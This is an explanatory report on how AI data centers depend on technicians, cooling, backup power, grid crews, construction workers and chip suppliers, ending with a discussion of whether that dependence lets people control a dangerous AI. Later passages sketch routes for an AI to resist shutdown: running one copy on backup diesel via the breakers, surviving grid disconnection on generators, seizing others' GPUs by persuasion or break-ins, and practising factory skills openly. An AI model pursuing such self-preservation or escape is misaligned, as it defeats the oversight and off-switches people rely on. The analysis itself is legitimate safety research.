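New designs could spread fairly quickly, since data centers typically replace their computers about every five years. A company that ordered robot-friendly racks today could have most of its computing in them by the early 2030s. The power and cooling equipment around the racks lasts longer and would change more slowly. For now, AI hardware seems to be getting less robot-friendly, because manufacturers are packing GPUs more tightly for speed, which makes the cabling harder to handle.

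### Who repairs the robots

Robots break down too, and if only people can fix them, data centers still depend on technicians, though less than before. Hong and colleagues hope that today's data center technicians will not simply become robot technicians. They propose building small robots from common parts to make them easier to repair.

Turyshev proposes that the robots maintain one another. At least two independent arms should be able to reach every critical part, or one arm should be able to move the other into position using a special fixture. Rail-mounted robots would carry tools and parts and recover the small flying robots that inspect the site for leaks and damage.

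If robots can repair each other, adding even one more can make it much rarer for a site to need a person. Suppose each robot breaks down after 1,000 hours of work on average, and another robot needs 24 hours to fix it. With two robots, both would be broken at the same time about once every two and a half years, and the site would then need a person. With three, it would take more than 30 years on average before all were broken at once.

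This calculation leaves out the most likely causes of a complete breakdown. A faulty software update could disable all the robots in a minute, and identical machines that started work on the same day may wear out together. A robot may have a fault that the other robots cannot repair, and each repair uses parts that somebody has to make. An operator could reduce the first two risks by using different models and updating them at different times, but using different models would lose some of the savings from shared parts.

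Robots are a long way from this in practice. Meta's workers still carry some of their machines from one building to another. The workstations in the Nvidia experiment ran unattended, with force limits to prevent damage, but Xiao and colleagues thank five people for operating the fleet of 16 arms. A research fleet probably needs more attention than a commercial one because its owners keep changing what it does.

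## Cooling and on-site power

A robot that could replace any server would be of little use in a building without cooling or electricity. Servers fail a few at a time, but one stopped pump or tripped breaker can take out whole rows of racks. Cooling caused very few of the interruptions in Meta's 32,000-GPU job, but crews were presumably maintaining the pipes and pumps.

### How heat leaves the building

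In a liquid-cooled server, a metal block called a cold plate sits on each GPU. Coolant flows through narrow channels in the plate, picks up heat, and returns through hoses to a coolant distribution unit, a cabinet containing pumps and a heat exchanger. The heat exchanger transfers the heat to a separate loop of building water. The building water carries the heat to chillers, which are large refrigeration machines, or directly to cooling towers or outdoor radiators.

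*The Infrastructure Behind AI* (Schulz and Ye, 2026) describes systems of this kind for racks that draw more than 200 kilowatts. *Resiliency considerations with direct liquid cooling* (Davis and Bizo, 2023) estimates that cold plates usually remove 70-80% of a server's heat and leave the rest to fans. Most liquid-cooled halls therefore have two cooling systems to maintain.

Software runs much of this equipment day to day. It reads temperatures, pressures and flow rates, adjusts pump speeds, and starts a standby pump when one fails. *Job Class Thermal Intent Aware Liquid Cooling Allocation for AI Data Centers* (2026) proposes a controller that would also set each rack's coolant valve according to the job the rack is running. In its example, six racks share one distribution unit, so extra flow to one rack leaves less for the others. Opening a valve too fast can also cause a pressure surge that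 exceeds the pipes' rating. An AI system with access to these controls could therefore damage the cooling system as well as run it.

### What the cooling crew does

The coolant needs regular attention. According to *Consensus and confusion in liquid cooling maintenance* (Davis, 2026), most large sites now use water with 25% propylene glycol, which protects against corrosion and bacteria. Purified water carries heat better, but it picks up metal from the pipes and needs more monitoring and treatment. Operators accept the poorer cooling partly because their staff already know how to maintain the glycol mix.

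StorageReview's *ASHRAE TC 9.9 Flags Four Ways Direct-to-Chip Cooling Loops Go Wrong* summarizes a May 2026 bulletin from ASHRAE, an engineering society that sets much of the industry's cooling guidance. The bulletin recommends laboratory tests of the coolant when a loop is first filled, after any large top-up, and at regular intervals. Many of the faults it describes start during construction but appear much later. Dissolved air escapes most readily from hot coolant, so bubbles can start causing trouble weeks after startup, once the servers are working hard. Welding strips the protective film from stainless steel, and if nobody restores it, iron gets into the coolant and clogs the cold plates.

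Davis finds that at large sites, building staff usually maintain the coolant distribution units while computer staff check the hoses and connections at the racks. Operators commonly install one or two more units than they need so that, as with spare servers, the first broken pump can wait for a repair.

If the repair never comes, software can also switch off servers. Heat is proportional to power, so a row with half its cooling left could still run about half its servers. Worn pumps and clogged filters would then gradually reduce a site's capacity instead of shutting it down.

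Leaks are harder to manage remotely. Software can cut power to a wet rack and close its valve if the valve is motorized, but it can't replace the bad fitting, refill the loop or bleed out the air. It is much less clear how quickly a neglected loop would deteriorate than how quickly a stopped one overheats. Liquid cooling on this scale is only a few years old, and Davis expects that strong agreement on how to maintain it will take years more.

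### Seconds without coolant

The time a rack has after its cooling stops depends on how much heat its materials can absorb:

temperature rise = power × time / heat capacity

A material's heat capacity is the energy needed to warm it by 1°C, about 4,200 joules for each kilogram of water. CUDO Compute's *Designing AI Factories* gives a power of about 120 kilowatts for a rack of Nvidia's GB200 generation. If that rack held 100 kilograms of water and the heat spread evenly through it, the water would warm by 20°C in 70 seconds (120,000 × 70 / 420,000).

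A hundred kilograms is probably too high. *Job Class Thermal Intent Aware Liquid Cooling Allocation for AI Data Centers* uses a heat capacity of 12,000 joules per degree for eight GPUs with their metal and water. A 72-GPU rack would have nine times that, equal to the heat capacity of 26 kilograms of water, and would warm by 20°C in 18 seconds. Turyshev assumes heavier hardware for the orbital data center. A 5-kilowatt cartridge there would warm by 0.4°C a second and use up a 25°C safety margin in about a minute.

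Even these estimates may be too slow, because once the pumps stop, the coolant in the hoses barely moves and each chip mainly heats the small amount in its own cold plate. In *Failure Analysis of Direct Liquid Cooling System in Data Centers* (2017), Alkharabsheh, Ramakrishnan and Sammakia switched off both pumps on a working rack. Processors at full load began throttling, or slowing down to reduce heat, after 23 seconds with coolant at 45°C and after 34 seconds with coolant at 20°C. At a quarter of full load, throttling began after 56 and 82 seconds, respectively.

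Those processors were rated at 160 watts, and today's AI chips draw several times as much. ASHRAE's *Data Center Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling Resiliency*, a call for research proposals, contrasts the roughly 30 seconds in this experiment with the 5 to 10 minutes over which air-cooled servers heat up. It adds that nobody has published safe rates of warming for liquid-cooled high-power chips. Vertiv's *Why your liquid cooling investment needs dedicated power protection* claims that a high-power chip can reach its limit in under a second, but Vertiv sells backup power for cooling systems.

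Whatever the exact figure, no technician could react in time. The chips protect themselves by slowing down and then shutting off. Turyshev calculates that the power has to go off within a few seconds at most, which is too short even for software to move the work elsewhere. People are needed to install and test the backup before a failure and to get the cooling running again afterwards.

ASHRAE notes that operators don't usually connect chillers and pumps to the batteries that protect the servers. When the grid fails, cooling therefore stops until the generators start, and the chillers then need time to restart. Air-cooled halls could usually get through this interruption without overheating, but a liquid-cooled rack may not.

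Engineers can close the gap by giving the pumps their own batteries and adding tanks of cold water. A tank needs about 14 tonnes of water to absorb one megawatt for ten minutes while warming by 10°C. Neither fix needs a person on site during the emergency, although someone eventually has to replace the batteries.

### The Sydney outage

On August 30, 2023, lightning hit electrical equipment 18 miles from a Microsoft data center site in Sydney. The grid voltage dipped at 08:41 UTC, and chillers in several buildings shut down. Data Center Dynamics' *Staffing levels* quotes Microsoft's final review of the incident at length.

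Some chillers restarted by themselves, but 13 did not. Technicians had to go up to the roofs to restart them by hand, one data center after another. By the time they reached the last five, the water in those chillers' loop was so hot that a built-in safeguard against chiller damage blocked the restart. Those five were among the seven chillers serving two neighboring halls, which needed at least four running.

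The halls took hours to overheat. The timeline in Brent Ozar Unlimited's *Why Australian Azure SQL DBs Went Down for 8+ Hours* (2023) shows that monitors first detected storage failures at 10:30, almost two hours after the voltage dip. At 11:34 the staff decided to shut down the two halls. With the servers off, the water cooled, and the chillers were running again at 12:12. Most services had recovered by 22:40, but the last did not recover until September 3. Some storage hardware had overheated. According to iTnews' *Microsoft had three staff at Australian data centre campus*, some customers lost every copy of their data for a time because so many storage machines were off or damaged.

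Microsoft first blamed its slow recovery from the Sydney outage on staffing. Moss, in *Microsoft's slow outage recovery in Sydney due to insufficient staff on site*, reports that the night team was as small as three people and that Microsoft raised it to seven. In its final review, Microsoft said the figure of three covered only the people able to reset chillers, and it now thought they would have been enough if they had started with the buildings under the heaviest load.

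Microsoft has an interest in looking adequately staffed, but the second explanation is plausible. The team restarted eight chillers, and the five it reached too late all served the same pair of halls. John Booth, a consultant, told Data Center Dynamics that three people is a normal night shift and that outside contractors often promise to arrive within four hours, which would have been too late here.

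Michael Hughes, who runs Microsoft's data centers in the region, said that the chillers should all have restarted automatically and that nobody should have needed to go to the roof. People rescued most of the site, but they were needed that night because of a software fault, which Microsoft has since fixed by updating the software that manages the chillers. Such fixes cover one cause at a time. w.media's *‘Thermal Event’ at Microsoft Azure data center causes an outage* describes a power sag in another Microsoft region, West Europe, that took all the cooling units offline, and the servers shut themselves down.

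### From the grid to the rack

The electrical equipment has a similar division of labor. Control Global's *Microsoft Australian East Data Center control system cyber incident* lists breakers, transfer switches, generators and battery monitors among the data center equipment with networked controls.

| Equipment | What software can do | What people have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Switchgear | Measure the current, open and close motorized breakers | Inspect and test breakers, replace damaged ones |
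| Transfer switches, which move the load between the grid and the generators | Switch over within seconds | Test the switches, repair worn contacts |
| Batteries | Track charge and temperature, take over the load instantly | Replace aging cells, deal with fires |
| Generators | Start, stop and share the load | Change oil and filters, refill tanks, repair engines |
| Rack power | Switch servers on and off | Replace failed power supplies and cables |

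All of this work happens at or near high voltage, so much of it requires a licensed electrician and a safe shutdown of part of the site. It comes up less often than server repairs, but if a breaker fails and no standby equipment can take over, everything downstream has no power until an electrician replaces it.

The equipment that is supposed to handle a power cut is also where many outages begin. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, asked 129 operators that had suffered major power-related outages for the most common causes. In Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk (2026), in *Annual outage analysis 2026*, 39% named the uninterruptible power supply, 34% the transfer switch from the utility, and 28% a generator. (Each operator could choose up to three.)

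### People as a cause of outages

Power was the primary cause of 45% of operators' latest serious outages in the Uptime Institute's 2025 survey, down from 54% a year earlier. Outages overall are becoming rarer, with half of operators having suffered a significant one in the previous three years, compared with 74% in 2020. The samples are small, with 96 answers to the question about causes, and Donnellan and colleagues do not yet focus on AI data centers because most are too new.

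In a 2026 survey, 92% of respondents said human error had played at least a minor part in their serious outages, and about three in ten called it a major factor. The most common mistake, named by 59% of respondents, was staff failing to follow procedures. In the 2025 survey, 87% of operators with a recent serious outage thought better management, processes or configuration would have prevented it.

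The Uptime Institute's survey doesn't show that a site without people would be far more reliable, although Microsoft's team suspected that the absence of people helped its undersea servers last. The survey's "human error" includes bad procedures, faulty installation and design mistakes, and a site would keep those flaws after its staff had left. The Uptime Institute also treats human error as a contributing factor instead of a root cause, so subtracting the outages linked to it wouldn't show how reliable an unstaffed site would be.

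Maintenance can cause outages, as two accidents in 2025 showed. A mistake during cooling system maintenance disabled the chillers at a CyrusOne data center, which stopped trading on CME's financial markets for 11 hours. In South Korea, a lithium-ion battery caught fire while workers were removing it from a government data center, and the fire destroyed hundreds of terabytes of data. Skipping the work is also risky, because chillers eventually fail without servicing and batteries become more dangerous with age.

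Automated systems can also malfunction. The share of outages that operators blamed on fire suppression systems rose by six percentage points in a year, and Donnellan and colleagues suggest that some of these systems went off by accident.

### How long the fuel lasts

Once the grid fails, a data center runs on stored energy. Operators usually size the batteries to last for minutes and commonly keep a day or two of diesel in the tanks. (At Microsoft's site near Atlanta the GPUs have neither, so they would stop almost immediately.)

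A large diesel generator produces roughly 4 kilowatt-hours of electricity per liter of fuel. A site drawing 100 megawatts would therefore burn about 25,000 liters an hour, or 600,000 liters a day, enough to fill around 20 tanker trucks. Refueling at that rate requires drivers, open roads and a supplier with diesel to spare, and the event that cut the power may have disrupted all of these. Only 65% of the operators in the Uptime Institute's 2026 survey included fuel supplies in their risk assessments.

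Fuel lasts far longer if the site sheds most of its load. A single 120-kilowatt rack needs perhaps 150 kilowatts including cooling, or 900 liters of diesel a day. Tanks that hold one day's fuel for the whole site would supply that rack for almost two years. One rack has 72 GPUs, close to the 80 chips that Huawei's researchers used to run a copy of DeepSeek V3.

Two years is an upper limit. A backup generator built to supply megawatts runs inefficiently at such a light load and might burn two or three times as much fuel per unit of electricity, which would cut the time to between seven and eleven months. Diesel can also go bad in storage. Engines need fresh oil and filters every few hundred hours, but a site that size has dozens of engines. Forty generators running in turn for 500 hours each would cover 20,000 hours, or more than two years, before any of them missed a service. They would have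 to share fuel and be able to power the same rack, and many sites don't connect their halls that way.

Without deliveries, backup power would keep a whole AI data center running for days at most, but it might keep a very small part running for months. An operator would never plan for this, but an AI system might if it controlled the breakers and only needed to keep one copy of itself running.

### Power plants inside the fence

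Some companies now use on-site power as more than a backup. Cleanview's *Meta's Data Center Strategy and the Mad Max Phase of the AI Boom* (2026) counts about 2 gigawatts of off-grid power already running at data centers and projects about 3 gigawatts by the end of 2026 and possibly 13 gigawatts a year later. In New Albany, Ohio, where Meta is testing repair robots, the gas pipeline company Williams is completing two 200-megawatt plants to supply Meta. The plants will power GPUs housed in tents, which Meta put up instead of ordinary buildings to roughly halve construction time.

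A data center with its own gas plant can run for as long as the pipeline supplies it, so it is not limited by how much diesel its tanks hold. Nobody has to drive the fuel in, and the site doesn't depend on the public grid or the crews who repair it.

An on-site plant that powers a data center all the time needs far more maintenance than backup generators. A backup engine may run for a few dozen hours a year, mostly in tests, while the engines or turbines in a full-time plant run for most of the year's 8,760 hours. This wears them down, so technicians have to service them on a schedule and eventually overhaul them. An off-grid site has no utility to fall back on, so operators can take one unit offline for this work only if the others can carry the load. Software can start, stop and balance the units, and can turn down the GPUs when one trips, but technicians still have to do physical repairs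 such as replacing a turbine blade.

Nobody yet knows how reliable on-site power plants will be. Donnellan and colleagues list this among the open questions about AI data centers, especially where the data center's owner, rather than a power company, runs the plant. They also report that shortages have pushed some developers to buy second-hand electrical equipment or parts from suppliers with no record in data centers, and that these purchases may already have caused several failures.

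If a plant breaks down, only a small group of specialists can fix it, many of them employed by the company that made the turbines or engines. A site with its own plant therefore needs fewer people from the electric utility and more from the equipment maker, and it cannot wait as long for them.

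## Grid supply, construction and replacement parts

Most data centers buy their electricity from the public grid, so some of the people they depend on never enter the site. Power lines store almost no energy, so power plants have to match demand at every moment. In the first seconds after a change in demand or a fault, generators automatically adjust their output and protective relays disconnect damaged lines before the fault spreads, but people do most of the slower work.

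Operators in control rooms decide which power plants run, watch how much current each line carries, and reroute power when something breaks. Plant staff start, inspect and overhaul the generating units. Line crews repair wires, poles and substations and trim trees that could fall on them. Pipeline workers, miners and drivers supply the fuel.

### New York's control rooms in 2020

In March 2020, 37 employees of NYISO, the operator of New York state's grid, moved into its control centers to keep Covid-19 from leaving them unstaffed. The arrangement lasted about two months, ending in May according to NYISO's *Keeping the Lights on in Unprecedented Times* (2026). They were 33 grid operators and managers, two facilities workers and two food service staff, according to Greentech Media's *New York’s Coronavirus Threat Pushes Grid Operators to Work and Live*. They worked 12-hour shifts at two sites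 15 miles apart. Daily Energy Insider's *In isolation, NYISO volunteers work to keep power running* reports that seven were on duty at a time, serving nearly 20 million New Yorkers.

Northey and Iaconangelo (2020) reported that NYISO thought its control room crews could live on site indefinitely. If COVID-19 had reached both control rooms at once, the utilities Consolidated Edison and National Grid would have helped run the grid.

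Power plants also depend on small teams. Electricity Forum's *America's Electricity is Safe From the Coronavirus* describes New York Power Authority plants that each rely on a handful of control room operators, whose skills make them hard to replace. The authority's chief executive said it might ask them to live on site, as it had during the 2003 blackout and Hurricane Sandy.

These cases show that a very small staff can direct a large grid for a couple of months. They are weak evidence that a grid could run without people, because line crews, plant mechanics and fuel suppliers kept working outside the control rooms. Control room work is also the part of grid operation that an AI system could take over most easily, because the information arrives on screens and the decisions go out as commands or phone calls. The workers who carry out the instructions given by phone would be harder to replace.

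### If the field crews stopped

Nobody has deliberately run a large grid without field crews, so we can only estimate how long one would last by reasoning from its parts. Suppose two separate lines supply a data center, each suffers lasting damage once in ten years on average, and crews take two days to fix one. If the failures were independent, both lines would be down together about once in 9,000 years. Without repairs, the site would lose its last line after 15 years on average (five years until the first failure and ten more until the second). The real figures would be worse because one storm can damage both lines.

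The grid behind those two lines would probably fail much sooner. Operators normally run a grid so that it can lose any single large line, transformer or power plant without a blackout. After a loss, they reroute power to restore that margin, and crews then repair the damage. Without crews, every loss is permanent, and the margin gets harder to restore each time. A grid with 1,000 major lines that each suffer lasting damage once a decade would lose about two a week. It might cope for months in calm weather, but a hurricane could cause months' worth of losses in an afternoon.

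Fuel also limits how long a power plant can run, and the limit depends on the type of plant. Coal plants commonly hold enough coal for weeks or a few months. Nuclear reactors run for 18 to 24 months between refuelings, but they need licensed operators on site the whole time. Wind, solar and hydroelectric plants need no fuel deliveries. Gas plants keep almost no gas on site and rely on pipelines, whose compressor stations also need maintenance.

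Meta's Hyperion data center in Holly Ridge, Louisiana, will depend heavily on gas. According to Louisiana Economic Development, a state agency, in its announcement *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project*, Meta's agreement with the utility Entergy includes seven new gas plants, three large batteries and extra output from an existing nuclear reactor. Meta has also committed to fund up to 2.5 gigawatts of clean, renewable energy.

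A reasonable guess is that a grid like Louisiana's would keep running for weeks or months without field crews, but only for days if the weather turned bad. Parts of it might run longer if software could disconnect most customers and use a few plants and lines to supply a small load.

### Building Hyperion

Building a data center takes far more people than running it or staffing the grid's control rooms. Fortune (2026) lists the main stages as preparing the site, putting up the buildings, and installing electrical infrastructure, cooling systems, networks and computers. Earthmovers, ironworkers and concrete crews do most of the early work, and electricians and pipefitters do much of the rest.

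Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* tracks construction of Meta's Hyperion data center through satellite images and regulatory filings. Crews began clearing land in December 2024 and were working on foundations by October 2025. In April 2026, two buildings had finished roofs, and installation of their cooling equipment was well advanced. As of Epoch AI's September 2026 update, the site had no working AI chips. Epoch AI projects that the first phase will open in January 2028, about three years after clearing began, with 1,632 megawatts of computing equipment.

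About 3,700 people were working on Meta's data center in March 2026, according to Goldman (2026), *Meta’s $27 billion AI data center is causing chaos*. Officials expected a peak of 5,000 within a couple of months, while some residents had heard 8,000. Crews worked 12-hour shifts, and heavy machinery ran around the clock. The area had so little housing that a subcontractor built a 130-acre complex with more than 300 RV sites. Meta has since enlarged its plan to nearly 10 million square feet and 5 gigawatts, and the state now estimates a peak workforce of 7,500.

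The region could not have supplied that many workers. The local branch of the electricians' union has 500 members, and nearly all who want work already have it, according to IBEW's *The DATA CENTER Surge*. Nobody yet knew how many electricians Hyperion would need.

Data center builders across the United States are looking for the same skilled workers. *Google data center lead says 'hundreds of thousands' of skilled trade jobs* (Fore, 2026) reports that the Google executive described these jobs as open. *Data Center Labor Shortage* (Voltgrid News, 2026) cites an industry estimate that US construction as a whole needs to hire 349,000 workers this year. It also cites a CNBC report that electricians are leaving Abilene, where OpenAI's best-known site is, for jobs that pay at least three times as much.

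The pay is better evidence of a shortage than the hiring estimates, which cover every kind of building and come partly from employers who would like more applicants. Higher pay can quickly draw electricians from other sites, but the total number grows slowly because an apprenticeship usually takes four or five years. *AI data center boom fueling a construction worker crunch* (Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett, 2026) reports that the demand is also raising costs for homes and other businesses. Existing data centers use the same trades for repairs, so the building boom could raise their maintenance costs too.

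Besides labor, data center projects face equipment shortages and local opposition, according to Martucci (2026) in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*. Martucci also cites a Goldman Sachs prediction that only 50-60% of planned data center capacity will come online.

### What construction robots do

Robots already do some of the work that supports Hyperion, though on a solar farm and not in the data center buildings. Ten machines from Built Robotics drive the steel piles for the solar panels. HostZealot's *Meta is using 65-metric-ton robots to build a solar power plant* (2026) reports that together they drive about 1,000 piles a day, or 100 per robot. They navigate by GPS, cameras and other sensors, and work on their own inside zones people have marked out.

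Built's chief executive, in an interview with theCUBE, cited a customer's time study in which the robots doubled the number of piles installed per hour of labor. The company also automates digging long cable trenches. Blattner, which builds solar farms, has signed a three-year contract for dozens of Built's robots. RoboticsTomorrow's *Blattner and Built Robotics Announce Contract to Improve Safety in Solar Construction* (2025) adds surveying, drilling and material handling to their tasks and describes the robots as assisting Blattner's crews.

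Other companies automate the steps after the piles are installed. At a solar complex in California, robots from the power company AES have installed 100 megawatts of panels. Energy Central's *This friendly robot just installed 100 MW of solar power* reports one panel a minute and up to 24 an hour for each worker, nearly double the usual output. Those rates imply that two or three people still work alongside the robot.

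Charge Robotics builds a small factory at the solar farm. Its assembly line joins the tracks, brackets and panels into 40-foot sections weighing about 800 pounds, and a robotic vehicle carries each section into place. According to MIT News, the process covers all the mechanical installation except pile driving. Together, Charge's and Built's machines could in principle do nearly all the mechanical work of building a solar farm.

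Electricians still have to connect solar panels to the transformers and to the inverters that convert the panels' output to alternating current. Developments Today's *Building Solar Farms Without Stopping* lists this among the tasks left to people, along with inspection, maintenance and testing before startup.

How much labor a robot saves depends on its task's share of the total hours. If pile driving took a tenth of the hours on a solar farm, doubling the piles per hour would cut the total by only 5%. Solar farms also suit robots unusually well, because the ground is open and thousands of steps are identical. Inside a data center, crews bend and weld pipe around obstacles, pull thick cables through narrow trays and connect thousands of wires. Built's progress outdoors is therefore weak evidence of how soon robots could wire a server hall.

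### Waiting for transformers and turbines

Some projects have enough workers but lack equipment. The largest transformers are made to order, and demand has grown faster than factory capacity. From 2019 to 2025, demand rose by 116% for substation transformers and 274% for generator step-up transformers, which raise the voltage of a power plant's output to that of the grid. POWER Magazine reports that suppliers fell an estimated 30% short of US demand for power transformers in 2025, and that prices have risen 77% since 2019.

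Wood Mackenzie's *Mind the gap* found that waits for step-up transformers shortened slightly in mid-2025, but warned that US tariffs could undo the improvement. In May 2026, pv magazine (2026) cited PwC analysts whose longest wait time was well above the averages from the 2025 survey. PwC's figure covers only the largest units, so it isn't directly comparable with those averages.

Gas turbines are at least as hard to get. GE Vernova's orders and reservations grew from 100 to 116 gigawatts in one quarter, according to Martucci's *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (2026). Jaffe (2026) puts the backlogs of its two main competitors, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi, at 69 gigawatts and 35 gigawatts, counting only large turbines for Mitsubishi. GE Vernova shipped only 3 gigawatts in the same quarter. At that pace its backlog would last almost ten years, so it can deliver in 2031 as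 promised only if it makes turbines much faster.

Siemens plans to raise its transformer capacity by 50% by 2030 (Penrod 2026, *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*). Some developers are turning to industrial boilers and steam turbines, which Robb (2026) describes as a faster route to power (*AI Data Centers Turn to Industrial Boilers and Steam Turbines for Power*). Others are looking for used gas turbines (EconoTimes, *Data Center Developers Seek Used Turbines as Orders Outstrip Capacity*).

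| Equipment | Wait for a new order | Date of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Power transformers (POWER Magazine) | 128 weeks on average | Mid-2025 |
| Generator step-up transformers (POWER Magazine) | 144 weeks on average | Mid-2025 |
| High-capacity transformers (pv magazine) | Up to four years | May 2026 |
| Siemens gas turbines (Penrod) | Three years or more | August 2026 |
| GE Vernova gas turbines (Martucci) | Delivery in 2031 | July 2026 |
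| Gas turbines generally (Robb) | Delivery in 2032 | September 2026 |

These waits affect new sites much more than existing ones. Suppose a site has 50 large transformers that last 40 years on average. Once their ages are spread out, it needs a new one roughly every ten months. With a four-year wait, about five would fail before a replacement ordered today arrived, so a stock of eight or ten spares would usually be enough. Building a second site of the same size would take 50 at once.

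The danger for an existing site is having no spare transformer of the right type. If a transformer fails, the operator might wait years for a replacement unless it can borrow or buy one from someone else.

### Where a replacement GPU comes from

A data center can keep a transformer for decades, but it has to replace GPUs and other computer parts continuously. Even if robots did all the repairs at a site, they would still depend on several other industries to produce and supply the spare GPU modules they install.

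A packaging plant joins the GPU's silicon to its memory, and a factory, often in Asia, then mounts the finished GPU on its circuit board. A GPU of the GB300 generation has two large processor chips and eight stacks of 12 memory chips each. The packaging plant places all of these on a base with extremely fine wiring, so that data can move between them fast enough. It then tests the result, since one bad connection can ruin the whole package.

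The memory comes from only three large manufacturers: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. They make the chips in their own factories, thin them, drill microscopic channels through them and bond them into stacks.

TSMC makes the processor chips, mostly in Taiwan. They start as a blank silicon disc, called a wafer, which goes through more than 1,000 steps over roughly three months. Machines deposit thin layers of material, print patterns on them with light, etch the patterns into them and measure the result. With memory, packaging, testing and server assembly, a GPU takes several months to make even without a queue. Buyers usually have to queue because all the large AI companies want production slots at the same few factories.

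TSMC's factories already make chips with little human handling. Carriers on overhead rails move the wafers between machines on a schedule set by software. Thousands of engineers and technicians still work there because the machines drift out of adjustment, wear out and need cleaning. As in a data center, software runs the process and people repair the equipment.

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on chips. Each machine has more than 100,000 parts, including mirrors from the German company Zeiss, and ASML's engineers help maintain the machines at its customers' factories. Chip factories also need very pure gases, light-sensitive chemicals and a steady supply of power and water.

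The research group AI Impacts points out that each step in this chain has only a few key companies, spread across the world, whose expertise other organizations have found difficult to copy. How long the dependence lasts will be determined partly by how quickly AI systems could acquire that expertise. For now, even a data center with perfect robots would need the work of people in many countries.

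A site cut off from these suppliers could keep more servers running by taking parts from broken ones. Suppose 60 of every 100 failed servers have a bad GPU board, the most common cause of crashes at IBM, and the other 40 have something else wrong. Robots or technicians could repair those 40 with parts from the 60. A site that would have lost 2% of its servers a month would then lose 1.2%, and would take nearly five years to lose half of them instead of under three.

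Stripping some servers for parts to repair others helps less as failures concentrate in one kind of part. It doesn't help with parts that wear out everywhere at about the same time, such as pump seals or fans. A rack full of working GPUs could stop for lack of a replacement seal that costs a few dollars.

### Maintaining capacity and adding to it

AI Impacts gives the lifetime of a GPU as five to seven years. If that is right, a company has to replace between a seventh and a fifth of its GPUs each year just to keep the same number. Doubling the number in a year would take five to seven times as many new ones, on top of those replacements. (As with the usual five-year replacement cycle, some of the old GPUs may still work.)

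The difference between construction and operating labor at the site is larger still. The Louisiana agency expects Hyperion to support about 1,000 operating jobs when it is finished, compared with 7,500 construction jobs at the peak. Louisiana Economic Development's *Hut 8 Selects Southeast Louisiana* lists about 1,000 construction workers at the peak of the first phase and at least 75 permanent jobs for a smaller site in the same state.

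Comparing a peak construction workforce with a permanent one is slightly misleading, because construction ends. If Hyperion takes five years to build and averages half its peak workforce, construction would take 18,750 worker-years, about as much labor as 19 years of operation. Each of the planned 5 gigawatts would take 3,750 worker-years to build and 200 workers to run.

On these assumptions, building data centers takes more labor than running them once capacity grows by more than about 5% a year. A company doubling its capacity in one year would need almost 20 times as many people to build the new capacity as to run what it already had. The 5-gigawatt figure is Meta's plan, and Epoch AI has found no concrete evidence that all of it will be at Holly Ridge. If the site ended up smaller but used the same construction crews, the gap between construction and operating labor would be wider.

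These numbers don't include the workers who make turbines, transformers and chips, or the utility crews who build new power lines. Most of them would also have much less to do if capacity only had to stay level. Maintenance still requires suppliers, but it uses a small part of their output, and spare parts can cover long supply interruptions.

An AI system that only had to keep running could therefore manage with a small staff, a storeroom of parts and a shrinking number of servers, but building its own new capacity would take thousands of construction workers for years and equipment that manufacturers have already promised to other customers. Work on that scale would also be hard to hide, since Epoch AI can track the construction of Hyperion's roofs in satellite photographs.

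An AI system could grow without new construction. If it ran on 1% of the world's GPUs, it could expand a hundredfold by taking over the rest, whether by renting them, persuading their owners or breaking in. Better software could also let it do more with the GPUs it had. Construction limits the world's total computing power, but it only limits a single AI system once that system already has most of that power.

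## Whether physical dependence gives people control

AI systems need people to repair servers, supply electricity and build data centers. This dependence gives people control only if they could withhold their help, and if doing so would stop a dangerous AI system before it found help elsewhere. The simplest reason to think people are safe is that an AI system that killed everyone who could maintain it would eventually stop running.

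### Killing the maintenance crew

In 2022 the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky compared losing a conflict with a very powerful AI system to everybody on Earth falling over dead within the same second. AI Impacts points out that the AI system would lose too. Its power plants would stop, broken parts would stay broken, and once its GPUs wore out nobody would make new ones. An AI system that wants something in the long term has to survive to get it, so on this argument it would spare the people who keep it running. (An AI system with no long-term goals might not care about surviving, but it would also have less reason to seize power.)

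AI Impacts argues that a very capable AI system that planned to take over the work would be risking its survival on untested skills, because much of the knowledge is unwritten and engineers pass it on by apprenticeship. Similarly, in his debate with Cotra, Lee says he thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished, leaving only the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. An AI system could practice first, but people would notice it running a chip factory far more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals.

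A reader commented that AI Impacts had not tried to consider the problem from the AI system's side and so had missed obvious partial solutions. One such solution is for the system to practice in the open. Cotra expects companies to train AI systems in the skills of chip factory workers because automating that work is profitable. People would then watch and pay for the practice without seeing it as a warning.

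The argument also shows only that an AI system would have a reason to keep its workers alive, not a reason to obey them. Governments, for example, depend on farmers for food but still tax them.

Lee made a broader case in his newsletter, Understanding AI, where he wrote that few if any robots can fix overhead power lines, drive delivery trucks or replace failing servers. This still holds for servers, since TechRepublic reports that the robots Meta is testing remain slower than technicians and work under supervision. Lee thinks keeping AI systems away from the controls of weapons and key infrastructure is a better use of effort than trying to prevent anyone from creating a hostile AI.

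### Electricity as an off switch

Some people who work on AI safety want to use AI's need for electricity as a safeguard. A large AI data center can't easily move or hide, and it usually has to ask a utility for power. When the owner applies, a government could require it to disclose which kinds of AI system will run there, who the customers are and how to shut the site down, and could refuse a connection if the answers were unsatisfactory. Later, a jump in the site's power use might reveal an undeclared training run. In an emergency, the government could cut the supply. Supporters see this as one layer of protection among several, useful because it would probably fail for different reasons than software safeguards do.

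Texas already has part of such a system, though its aim was to protect the grid. A law signed in June 2025 lets the state's grid operator, ERCOT, remotely disconnect data centers and other large users when the grid is under extreme stress, according to Inside Climate News' *Texas Grid Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers*. The law's connection rules apply to new customers above a default threshold of 75 megawatts, according to COMPASS (2025), a University of Texas summary. These customers must also tell the utility about backup generators that could carry at least half of their demand, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill 6 Positions Texas to Better Manage Large Electrical Loads*.

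However, disconnecting a data center from the grid does not necessarily stop its computers. In an energy emergency, ERCOT can direct a large customer either to cut its use or to run on its own generators. Both relieve the grid equally, but on generators an AI system could keep running until the fuel ran out.

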